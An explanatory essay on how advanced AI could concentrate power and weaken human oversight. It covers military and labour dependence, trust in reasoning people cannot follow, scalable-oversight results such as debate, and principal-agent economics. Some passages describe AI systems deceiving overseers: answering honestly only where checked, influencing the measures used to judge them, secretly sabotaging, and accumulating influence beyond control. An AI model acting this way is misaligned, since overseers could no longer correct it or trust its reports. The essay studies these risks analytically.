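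A coup could succeed without a fully automated army. The 80,000 Hours profile notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the other troops to stay in barracks. In Moscow, an obedient machine unit might have stormed the parliament in Alpha's place, although the human tank crews outside could still have fired on the machines. The first automated units would therefore matter most where the remaining soldiers were undecided.

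Human soldiers also protect civilians even when they don't refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand by while others do. Drones would not restrain a government in this way, because they have no relatives among the civilians. AI could also help the police find the organisers of a protest before it starts, in which case no soldier would have to decide whether to obey an order to suppress it.

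Machines could refuse too if their developers trained them to reject unlawful orders. Their refusal might even be more reliable than human conscience, since every copy would refuse at once and none would have a family to threaten. But somebody has to decide what counts as unlawful, and whoever can retrain the system can change that definition. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar describes how a well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its systems if a government tried to seize power with them. Audits for secret loyalties would prevent companies from staging coups, but they would also remove this safeguard.

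### Officials

Officials can resist a ruler by delaying, leaking, resigning or applying a bad rule leniently. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, so the refusals didn't save the prosecutor's job. But the public learned from them that something was wrong, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

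An AI system that drafted a letter of dismissal would not resign in protest. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI administrators to appeal to governments partly because the systems, if they stay under control, won't take bribes, build up power of their own or defy orders out of personal conviction. Citizens would welcome some of this, since clerks who have the discretion to overlook a cruel rule can also use it to demand money or turn away people they dislike. A government that replaced those clerks with AI could remove both the leniency and the abuse in the same reform.

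Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials can remove a head of state, and that boards and executives can remove the head of a company. A leader with loyal AI systems could carry out his wishes without these people.

Officials could also lose their power without losing their jobs. Hadshar's profile includes an invented scenario in which an American president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. The government's economic models, which run on one company's software, predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and let China pull ahead, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger serves the national interest, and nobody sees a reason to oppose it, though everyone involved is free to.

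### Workers

Hadshar calls labour a valuable good that nobody can seize, unlike land, which a stronger neighbour can take. Governments can lock workers up, and some have forced prisoners to dig canals, but forced labour needs guards and is poorly suited to work that takes care or initiative. In August 1980 strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard made Poland's communist government accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had about ten million members. Sixteen months later the government suppressed it with soldiers and police who obeyed orders, so the workers' power to refuse depended on whether soldiers were willing to refuse too.

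Workers can also limit what the powerful attempt. Running Amazon takes about 1.5 million people, according to the 80,000 Hours profile. Anyone who plans something on that scale has to persuade a great many people that it is good, or at least tolerable, which, Hadshar told Qureshi, "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be".

She expects AI to lift the limit because it makes money much easier to turn into work. A billionaire who hires people has to put up with refusals, and he can't create more workers on demand. With AI, he could run more copies and use the profits to buy more chips. The supply of chips and electricity would still limit how far he could expand, but he would no longer be constrained by his workers' moral objections.

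### Taxpayers

Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years. He recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots, and its members used this to make him accept new limits on his power. Taxpayers can rarely refuse outright, but they can hide income, work less or demand something in return. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that states also invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

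Rulers who get their money from oil instead of from taxing the public can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families and ignore demands for representation. Political scientists call their countries rentier states. If AI companies came to pay most taxes, rulers would have what Olson calls an encompassing interest in those companies and no longer in the public. A government might then lose more revenue by offending a chief executive than by closing schools.

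Oil does not always have this effect. Norway discovered large fields in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and minerals to promote dictatorship. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in who pays for them. But oil did not replace Norwegian workers, soldiers or civil servants, so its case tests only one of the four kinds of dependence.

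### Losing influence without a coup

A loss of this kind can happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems run on human work and thought, so they break down if they neglect human needs too badly. People easily overlook the second reason because they have never seen a society that runs without human work and thought.

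In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because they have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, companies would have more reason to serve the owners of AI, or the AI systems themselves if they controlled money. Each company might replace its staff only because its competitors were doing so. National income could rise quickly during this change, which would make it hard to notice that most people were losing influence on the economy.

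Culture has also depended on people to carry it. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them or lose out to the beliefs of a more successful neighbour. This protection would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read. A mild example occurred in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even another company's model behave in the same way, so the personality survived without any human community having to adopt it.

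Human culture could still flourish on a smaller scale. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and share their art but little influence over the states around them.

Farrell and Shalizi want people to keep their freedom by setting powerful systems against one another, so that the state might correct the economy, or public opinion might correct the state. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the connections between these systems can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both lawmakers and smokers. Correcting one system can also move the problem to another. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend on a state that has stopped depending on them. If the state regulates AI-made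 culture to protect people, it gains power over what they believe. Giving voters more control over the state would help only as long as they could still form their own opinions.

The argument may overstate how much good treatment depends on being useful. Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensions and care for old people, most of whom no longer work. This is poor evidence of how a state would treat people if hardly anyone had bargaining power, because old people vote and workers who expect to grow old have a reason to support them. Abolitionists and suffragists won part of their case by changing what others thought was right, which suggests that moral beliefs restrain the powerful to some extent. Kulveit and colleagues' theory is a warning about what would happen if those beliefs were the only restraint.

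### Who the yogurt is

In an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots*, scientists accidentally create a superintelligent yogurt. It offers to solve America's problems in exchange for a hundred-year lease on Ohio. Later it gives the government a plan to pay off the national debt and warns that the plan must be followed exactly. The government doesn't follow it exactly, and the economy collapses, as the yogurt had foreseen. The yogurt demands supreme power in return for rescuing the economy, gets it, and uses it to leave for space.

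In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho takes the yogurt to stand for the human elite that will come out of the AI revolution with new forms of power, though most viewers would take it to stand for AI. He therefore asks "who controls those who control the AI", and doubts that tyranny by AI's owners would be much better than a catastrophe caused by AI itself.

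The plot doesn't fit his reading perfectly, because the yogurt wins by being cleverer than everyone else, while Carvalho's elite would only need to own something cleverer. His economic argument is stronger than the allegory. He writes that until now, people with money have depended on people with skills and on ordinary workers, who have depended on them in turn. If AI and robots ended this mutual dependence, the elite would have a reason to undo public education and no reason to support a basic income for people without work. They might withdraw into self-sufficient palaces. In the worst case, they might see no reason for everyone else to exist once machines could provide the same services with less energy.

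Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to study. The scenario also assumes an elite with little affection for other people. But the very rich have relatives, old friends, home towns and sometimes religions, and many give money to strangers without wanting anything in return. These attachments and this generosity would matter less if competition rewarded the owners who spent least on others.

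### Four reasons for doubt

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with better ones. The calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sum to do. Carvalho replies that workers displaced by industrial machines could move up to jobs that needed more thought, whereas AI may leave no such jobs. Rulers would still depend on people if a few essential jobs resisted automation, because the people who did them could bring everything to a halt. But there might not be many of these workers, and a ruler could afford to pay a small group very well. Good wages would not prove that workers were safe, either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

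A second objection is that most powerful people would lose too. Senators, generals, bankers and the owners of second-rank AI companies do not want to be ruled by a handful of rivals, and they are well placed to resist. Hadshar accepts this as the strongest objection to her view, but she doubts that these people would act in time, since events might move very fast and those gaining power would hide what they were doing. Each might also hope to be on the winning side. Franz von Papen and other German conservatives helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933 because they expected to control him, and within eighteen months his men had murdered several of their associates.

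AI could also strengthen the weak. Millions of people with good AI advisers could follow legislation, detect corruption and organise far more quickly than voters can today, and Hadshar thinks the majority might become more powerful than ever. Much would depend on how far the public's AI systems lagged behind the best ones. The same tools would also help conspirators organise, and people with more computing power could run more copies of AI systems. Stead and Hobbs report that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, that Nvidia made 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

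Those figures are less one-sided than they look. The company that designs most of the chips needs a company in Taiwan to make them, so a ruler who relied on AI would still depend on foreign firms and their engineers. Suppliers can refuse to cooperate, as soldiers can. Stead and Hobbs call a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power. A chip supplier's refusal would take effect slowly, however, because the ruler's existing chips would keep working for years.

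Finally, a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign rivals to bring it down. When Qureshi pointed out that tyrannies have always fallen in the end, Hadshar answered that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies and that the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that were run differently. Several AI-powered states might also use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world between them, if that proved technically possible. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar adds that dictators die, but AI systems could go on applying a dictator's values after his death. A ruler that secure would have less need to torture dissidents, since they could not threaten him, but he would also no longer need to listen to them.

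If AI stopped improving now, Hadshar would expect companies to gain influence within the range history has already shown, but she would not expect extreme concentration of power. Her forecast of extreme concentration depends on AI that can do most or all human work, including that of soldiers and technicians, and on a few people controlling the best systems.

### Earlier attempts to do without one's subjects

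Rulers have tried before to stop depending on their own people. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea and trained them as slave soldiers, called mamluks. The mamluks had no relatives among the Egyptians and owed everything to their master. In Japan in the 1870s, the new imperial government gave rifles to conscripted commoners and found it no longer needed the samurai, the hereditary warriors. It abolished their stipends in 1876, and when some of them rebelled the next year, the conscripts defeated them. Carvalho mentions the samurai as an example of how quickly a group can lose its place when its skills stop mattering.

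The continuity view explains much of this. A president or chief executive who ruled through AI would have familiar human ambitions, and the people he no longer needed would lose their privileges much as the samurai did. But Japan's government stopped needing the samurai only by coming to need conscripts, who can mutiny. Nobody has yet ruled through followers who could not refuse, so the threat from a human ruler with AI fits the mixed view best.

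Such a ruler might not be independent, though. In 1250 the mamluks killed the young sultan who had just inherited them, and they and their successors ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. A dictator's AI systems might also turn on him, and he would have no human guards left.

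## Relying on reasoning one cannot follow

People depend on one another for knowledge as well as for labour. A ruler who no longer needed soldiers would still need someone to tell him whether a drug was safe or a dam would hold, and he could seldom check the answer himself. If AI systems became the best source of such answers, he and everyone else would have to trust reasoning they might not understand. People already trust human experts in this way, often sensibly. Whether they could sensibly trust AI depends on what makes trust in experts reasonable.

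### Believing what other people have checked

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists some things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but he doesn't have time to look into them all, and some might always be beyond him. For example, he believes that the physics of relativity is correct, but he struggled with first-year calculus and can't read the books that support it.

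Hardwig argues that relying on reasoning one cannot follow can still be rational. If a patient has good reasons to think that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has a good reason to accept it, even if she would not understand the doctor's evidence. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

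Experts have to defer to each other too, even within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and another 50 collecting data, then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. None of the 99 was a theorist, so none could have revised physical theory if the result called for it.

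Hardwig thinks a chain of trust, however long, has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics paper, it ends with many people who each have part of the evidence, and Hardwig suggests that the team might know the result even though no single member does. If an AI system reached a conclusion by reasoning that no human could follow, the chain would not end with any person who had the evidence, and no group of people could put it together by pooling what they knew.

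### How laypeople judge experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argues that people need not trust experts blindly. He asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Most of the methods he discusses do not require the novice to understand the subject, but several work only because other people do.

A medical degree shows that other doctors examined its holder and were satisfied. Their approval is worth something because they could tell good answers from bad ones. People could examine an AI system too, but only on questions they knew how to mark. A system far more capable than its examiners might get the same marks as one only slightly more capable, and the exam would give no evidence of how it reasons on questions too hard for them to mark.

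Laypeople can also listen to experts who disagree. Goldman thinks that if one expert has an answer to every objection while her opponent has none, a listener has some reason to think her better informed, even if he can't judge the answers. He warns that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression, and presumably an AI system that makes dozens of claims in a short conversation could too. If no human could follow such a system's reasoning, only another AI system could act as its opponent.

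People can judge an expert's stake in the outcome without understanding her reasoning, so they could still do this if nobody could follow the reasoning. Passengers who know nothing about aircraft can take some comfort from having the pilot on board, and people can be wary of an expert who gains from a particular answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the research funded by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of the research funded by drug companies. But an AI system that flew an aircraft would not die in a crash, and nobody knows what else, if anything, it would have to lose, though people would know more about what its owner had to gain.

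Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true earns the trust of people who don't know how she makes them, and people could come to trust an AI system in the same way.

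However, a good record is weak evidence about rare failures. If a system has made 1,000 decisions without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Even that estimate assumes the next decision will be like the previous ones. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) sees two more problems when the gap in ability is radical. A system that governed people would change the world so much that they could hardly tell how things would have gone without it. It might also understand its overseers well enough to anticipate and influence the measures they used to judge it.

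The simplest check is to look at the result. A driver whose car starts again can tell that the repair worked without knowing what the mechanic did. Goldman points out that success is unlikely to be luck when there are countless ways to fail, as there were when engineers first tried to land a spacecraft on the moon. This check doesn't require anyone to follow the reasoning, so AI threatens it least. But it works only if laypeople can recognise success and a failure would not be a disaster.

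### Hidden reasoning and reasoning beyond human reach

Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might be unable to follow an AI system's reasoning. The reasoning may be opaque, meaning that people lack access to it or the tools to read it, or incomprehensible, meaning that they could not follow it even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion may be very hard to read, but Rost thinks a sufficiently diligent citizen could follow it because the judge's mind works in much the same way as the citizen's. An AI system, however, might reach its decisions by a process that no human mind could run.

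Opacity is the less fundamental problem, but it can last a long time. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret. The court could not make the company disclose them, so it required a warning to judges instead. Later research found that the program predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

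With more advanced systems, the obstacles are technical as well as legal. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better tools might reverse this, but they would not help with reasoning that was truly incomprehensible.

Incomprehensibility is harder to define exactly. A language model works by arithmetic, and a person with enough paper could do each step without understanding the model any better at the end. A model that uses a trillion parameters performs roughly two trillion operations to produce a single word, which would take about 63,000 years at one operation a second. People want an account of the reasoning that is accurate and short enough to grasp, and reasoning is incomprehensible if no such account exists. It is difficult to establish that none exists, because people may have failed to find it. Mathematicians, for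 example, often discover a much shorter proof years after the first one.

Rost thinks incomprehensibility would be normal for a superintelligence. A superintelligence whose advantage came from mental operations that humans cannot perform would lose that advantage if it had to reason in ways humans can follow. But an AI system might be ahead mainly because it reads more, works faster and tries more ideas. People might then be unable to find its answers themselves but able to understand them once they saw them.

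Chess provides some evidence on this because the best programs are far beyond any human. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its internal workings for concepts that did not appear in human play. They kept those that another AI system could learn from examples, then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them too. The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

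Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may know things about chess that no human does, but that this knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". Their evidence supports this for the concepts they tested, although only four players took part and practice might explain some of their improvement. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had already discarded concepts that were hard to teach. The experiment therefore shows that humans can learn some of what looked like superhuman intuition, but not how much of the rest they could learn.

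### Knowing who will win

AI safety researchers use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for cases where someone is sure that a much better chess player will win but cannot predict that player's moves. Anyone who could always predict a chess engine's moves could play as well as the engine by copying them. The term comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found it impossible to write realistically about characters much more intelligent than himself.

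Trusting someone more capable doesn't always require understanding their reasoning. A patient who can't predict what her surgeon will do next can still expect to recover. But a spectator's confidence in a chess engine depends on knowing the engine's goal as well as its skill. Suppose someone had secretly programmed it to play well for 40 moves and then lose. The spectator couldn't tell whether a strange sacrifice on move 20 was a brilliant attack or preparation for the defeat. The engine's skill would make her prediction worse, because she would expect it to win when it was using that skill to lose.

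A more capable system is therefore more likely to achieve its aim, but not more likely to produce a result people like. People can usually make a reasonable guess at a human expert's aim. If they were unsure of an AI system's aim, they would have to judge each of its proposals separately, which would be harder the more capable the system was.

### Weak judges and strong systems

Researchers in scalable oversight are trying to measure how much harder supervision becomes when the supervisor is the weaker party. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Because no superintelligence is available to test, most experiments use a weak language model, or a person without the relevant knowledge, to judge a stronger model.

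In debate, the best-known procedure, two strong models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong, the judge doesn't have to check them all, because the opposing model can point to the mistake. Debate fails if the judge can't assess that step, or if the opposing model detects signs of a mistake but can't find it.

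Experiments so far give debate moderate support. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate between models that had read the stories. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate led to better judgements than consultancy on every kind of task, but it clearly outperformed letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate also helped when the weaker judge's verdict served as a reward for training the stronger model, which is closer to how developers would use the method.

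In debate experiments with hidden texts, the judge has not read the story but would understand it if the researchers handed it over, and can understand any passage that a debater quotes. The successes of debate in these experiments are therefore weak evidence about how well it would work when the judge could not follow the reasoning even with everything in view.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) tries to measure what happens to oversight as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen grows. It treats oversight as a game between the two and gives them ratings like those of chess players. It also considers a ladder of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. The gap here is 400 rating points, at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about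 9% of the points available in their games.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden killers | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

Even debate, the best of these, works only about half the time, and success rates fall further when the systems are stronger. Adding more steps to the ladder does not easily solve this. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, and failures are independent, all five succeed about 59% of the time. Ten smaller steps that each succeed 95% of the time raise that only to about 60%. Smaller steps help much only if the risk of failure at each step falls faster than the number of steps rises. The four games are simplified stand-ins for real supervision, so the percentages are not forecasts. The results do suggest that oversight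 gets worse gradually as the gap widens, at a rate that depends heavily on the task.

### Seven hundred mathematics papers

Mathematics became the largest real test of these questions in autumn 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* had presented attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, which an unreleased model had largely written. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

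About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A mathematician who trusts the small checking program needs to read only the definitions and the final statement, even if the proof runs to thousands of lines. If the definitions and statement correctly express the original problem, she can be confident that the theorem is true without following any of the argument.

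Human readers had to check the other results, and they soon had trouble keeping up. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one withdrawn manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding this error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts made up about 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum for the share with problems because few people had read most of the others.

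Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a machine-checked proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, because outsiders would need them to judge the model's track record.

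Some of the papers were hard to check because they were badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". This looks more like opacity than incomprehensibility, since a better writer could presumably have explained the same ideas. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had seen were better at citing other people's work.

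Even when a computer has checked a proof, the version it checked may differ from the one people read. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then compared the written proof with the Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example in which the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the one the computer had checked, so the computer had not verified the argument people were reading.

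Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. The mismatch may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to learn from the proof, because the explanation written for humans could be wrong even if the result is right.

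On 26 October OpenAI also said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the basic forces of nature, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct. Until others can see it, the public has to rely on the committee, much as Hardwig relied on physicists for relativity, but the committee has to get its evidence from the proof itself because no human produced it.

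### Results that take too long to check

In chess and in Lean proofs, people agree in advance on what counts as success, learn the result quickly, and lose little if an attempt fails. Medicine often works this way too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. Patients could tell whether the pain had gone, and researchers can compare people who take a drug with people who don't. If an AI system proposed a drug for reasons nobody understood, a well-run trial would still show whether it worked.

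Advice is harder to judge by its results when it concerns a policy meant to last for decades. Suppose an AI system recommends a treaty and predicts that it will reduce the yearly chance of a major war from 1% to 0.5%. If the prediction is right, the chance of 20 years without such a war is about 90%. If the treaty has no effect, the chance is about 82%. Twenty years without a major war would therefore be very weak evidence that the advice was good. It would take nearly 600 such years for the evidence to favour the prediction over no effect by 20 to 1. Nor could anyone observe what would have happened over the same period without the treaty.

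People may also disagree about what counts as success, such as whether a plan that makes a country richer but its towns emptier has worked. Rost argues that when a system is far more capable than its overseers, it may be the only one able to tell whether a measure such as income or life expectancy still reflects what people care about. The overseers would then have to rely on the system to choose the standard they judge it by.

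Human governments have always made decisions whose results nobody could check in time. But when a finance minister defends a 30-year pension reform, other economists can judge it without waiting for the result, by examining her assumptions and saying which ones they doubt. If an AI gave advice on a long-term policy and people could not follow its reasoning, they would be unable to check either the reasoning or the result before deciding.

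People who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning could still reduce the problem by testing parts of a policy first. A city could try a new transport plan in one district, and a government could check the system's predictions about next year before relying on its predictions about the next 50. This works best when the parts resemble the whole. A system that is good at forecasting next year's tax revenue may still be wrong about how a society will change over two generations, and a misaligned system might give honest answers only where people could check them.

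### AI systems as rival experts

One reply is that people could ask a second AI system to check the first. As long as several advanced systems competed to find each other's mistakes, people might keep a good deal of control without understanding any of them.

Goldman's analysis shows when a second opinion is worth having. Suppose an adviser, X, endorses a claim, and then a second adviser, Y, endorses it too. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the claim is true become

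prior odds × P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false) × P(Y endorses | X does, true) / P(Y endorses | X does, false)

The last fraction measures how much evidence Y's agreement adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

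In an invented example, a person initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. The first AI adviser endorses 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and it endorses this claim, which raises her confidence to 82%. The table shows what happens when a second adviser agrees.

| Second adviser | Agrees with the first if the claim is true | Agrees with the first if the claim is false | Her confidence |
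|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| Has similar training | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 82% |

Existing AI models are probably closer to the middle row than to the top one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options and the errors are random, they would agree only about a third of the time. The study also found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when different companies had made them. Models share much of their training text and often learn to please similar human or automated judges, so they are most likely to share an error when the text is wrong or when a false answer appeals to the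 judges.

AI models can still be useful critics. The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about the new papers, and it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". Hansen's team asked GPT-6 Astra about the estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper, and its answer supported their concern. So models sometimes criticize work by other models from the same company. But neither answer settles whether the mathematics is wrong, and a chatbot may agree with doubts implied by the question. The comparison between the paper and the Lean code is better evidence, because other mathematicians can repeat it.

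Goldman thinks agreement counts for more when the second expert reached her view by a different route, for example by running her own experiment. Likewise, an AI model that tests a drug in a laboratory should add more support than one that rereads the first model's argument. Lean's checking program adds even more, because a persuasive argument cannot make it accept an invalid step. No such program exists for a treaty or a pension reform, so people would have to rely on AI advisers that might share a mistake or a reason to mislead them. Disagreement between the advisers would be more informative than agreement, since people could conclude that at least one was wrong without following the reasoning of either.

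## Holding a more capable agent to account

A government that followed an AI adviser it could not check would be in an extreme version of a familiar position. Shareholders rely on managers who know the business better than they do, and parliaments leave technical decisions to specialists. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. They have worked out in some detail how a principal can get good work from an agent who knows more and may have different aims. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) gives the common law definition of the same relationship, in which the agent acts "subject to the principal's right of control", but that right is of little use to a principal who can't tell when to exercise it.

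### What it costs not to see

Suppose a company owner hires a manager to win a contract worth $100,000. He has an 80% chance of winning it if he works hard and a 40% chance if he coasts, and he dislikes hard work enough to want $10,000 for it. If the owner could watch him, she would pay him $10,000 to work and expect to keep $70,000. But she sees only whether he wins, so she has to offer him a bonus for winning. A bonus of *b* dollars makes hard work worth his while if

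*p* × *b* − 10,000 ≥ *q* × *b*

where *p* is his chance of getting the bonus if he works and *q* is his chance if he coasts. The bonus therefore has to be at least 10,000/(*p* − *q*), or $25,000. The manager can expect $20,000 on average, which is $10,000 more than he wanted for the work. Economists call this extra an agency rent. He gets it because the owner can neither watch him nor fine him for failing.

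| Manager | *p* | *q* | Bonus needed | Manager's rent | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 40% | $25,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| More capable | 90% | 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $72,000 |
| More capable, and able to fake a win | 90% | 70% | $50,000 | $35,000 | $45,000 |

A manager who is better only at winning contracts leaves the owner better off. But a more capable manager might also be better at producing a contract that looks sound until he has collected his bonus. In the last row, he still wins 40% of the time when he coasts, and fakes a win another 30% of the time. The owner has to pay much more to make honest work attractive. Her loss is limited, though, because if *q* rose above 72%, she could stop offering a bonus, let him coast, and still expect $40,000.

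The loss is limited because the manager in the example can only work, coast or fake a win, and can't, for instance, empty the company's bank account.

### Whether a cleverer agent is a worse problem

In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt calls the economics and law of agency "robust analytic frameworks" for many of the problems that AI agents raise. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the economics also casts doubt on some of the more frightening predictions. He wrote *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) in reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that machine learning would make measurable goals much easier to pursue than what people actually want. In Christiano's scenario, companies increase their profits by manipulating customers, the police reduce complaints and give people a false sense of security, and some systems accumulate influence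 until people can no longer recover control.

Hanson took this to mean that as agents became more capable, their rents would grow so fast that people would end up worse off than before. He instead expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide more of what they do, when results are noisy, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that it is harder when agents are cleverer. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson calls "infinitely smart", and the losses in these models are usually modest.

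Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to run the kingdom. It is not obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer agents, and Hanson suspects the child would do better. Real child monarchs have fared both well and badly. Louis XIV of France inherited the throne at four, and his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, left him a stronger monarchy while extracting a huge agency rent, amassing one of the largest private fortunes of the century. Edward V of England became king at twelve in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was governing as his protector, took the throne within three months, and the boy disappeared. Richard was probably no cleverer than Mazarin, but he had armed followers and a claim to the crown. This supports Hanson's view that cleverness is not what makes an agent dangerous. However, a child ruler has other adults nearby who can judge a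 regent, while humanity would have no one comparable to judge its AI agents.

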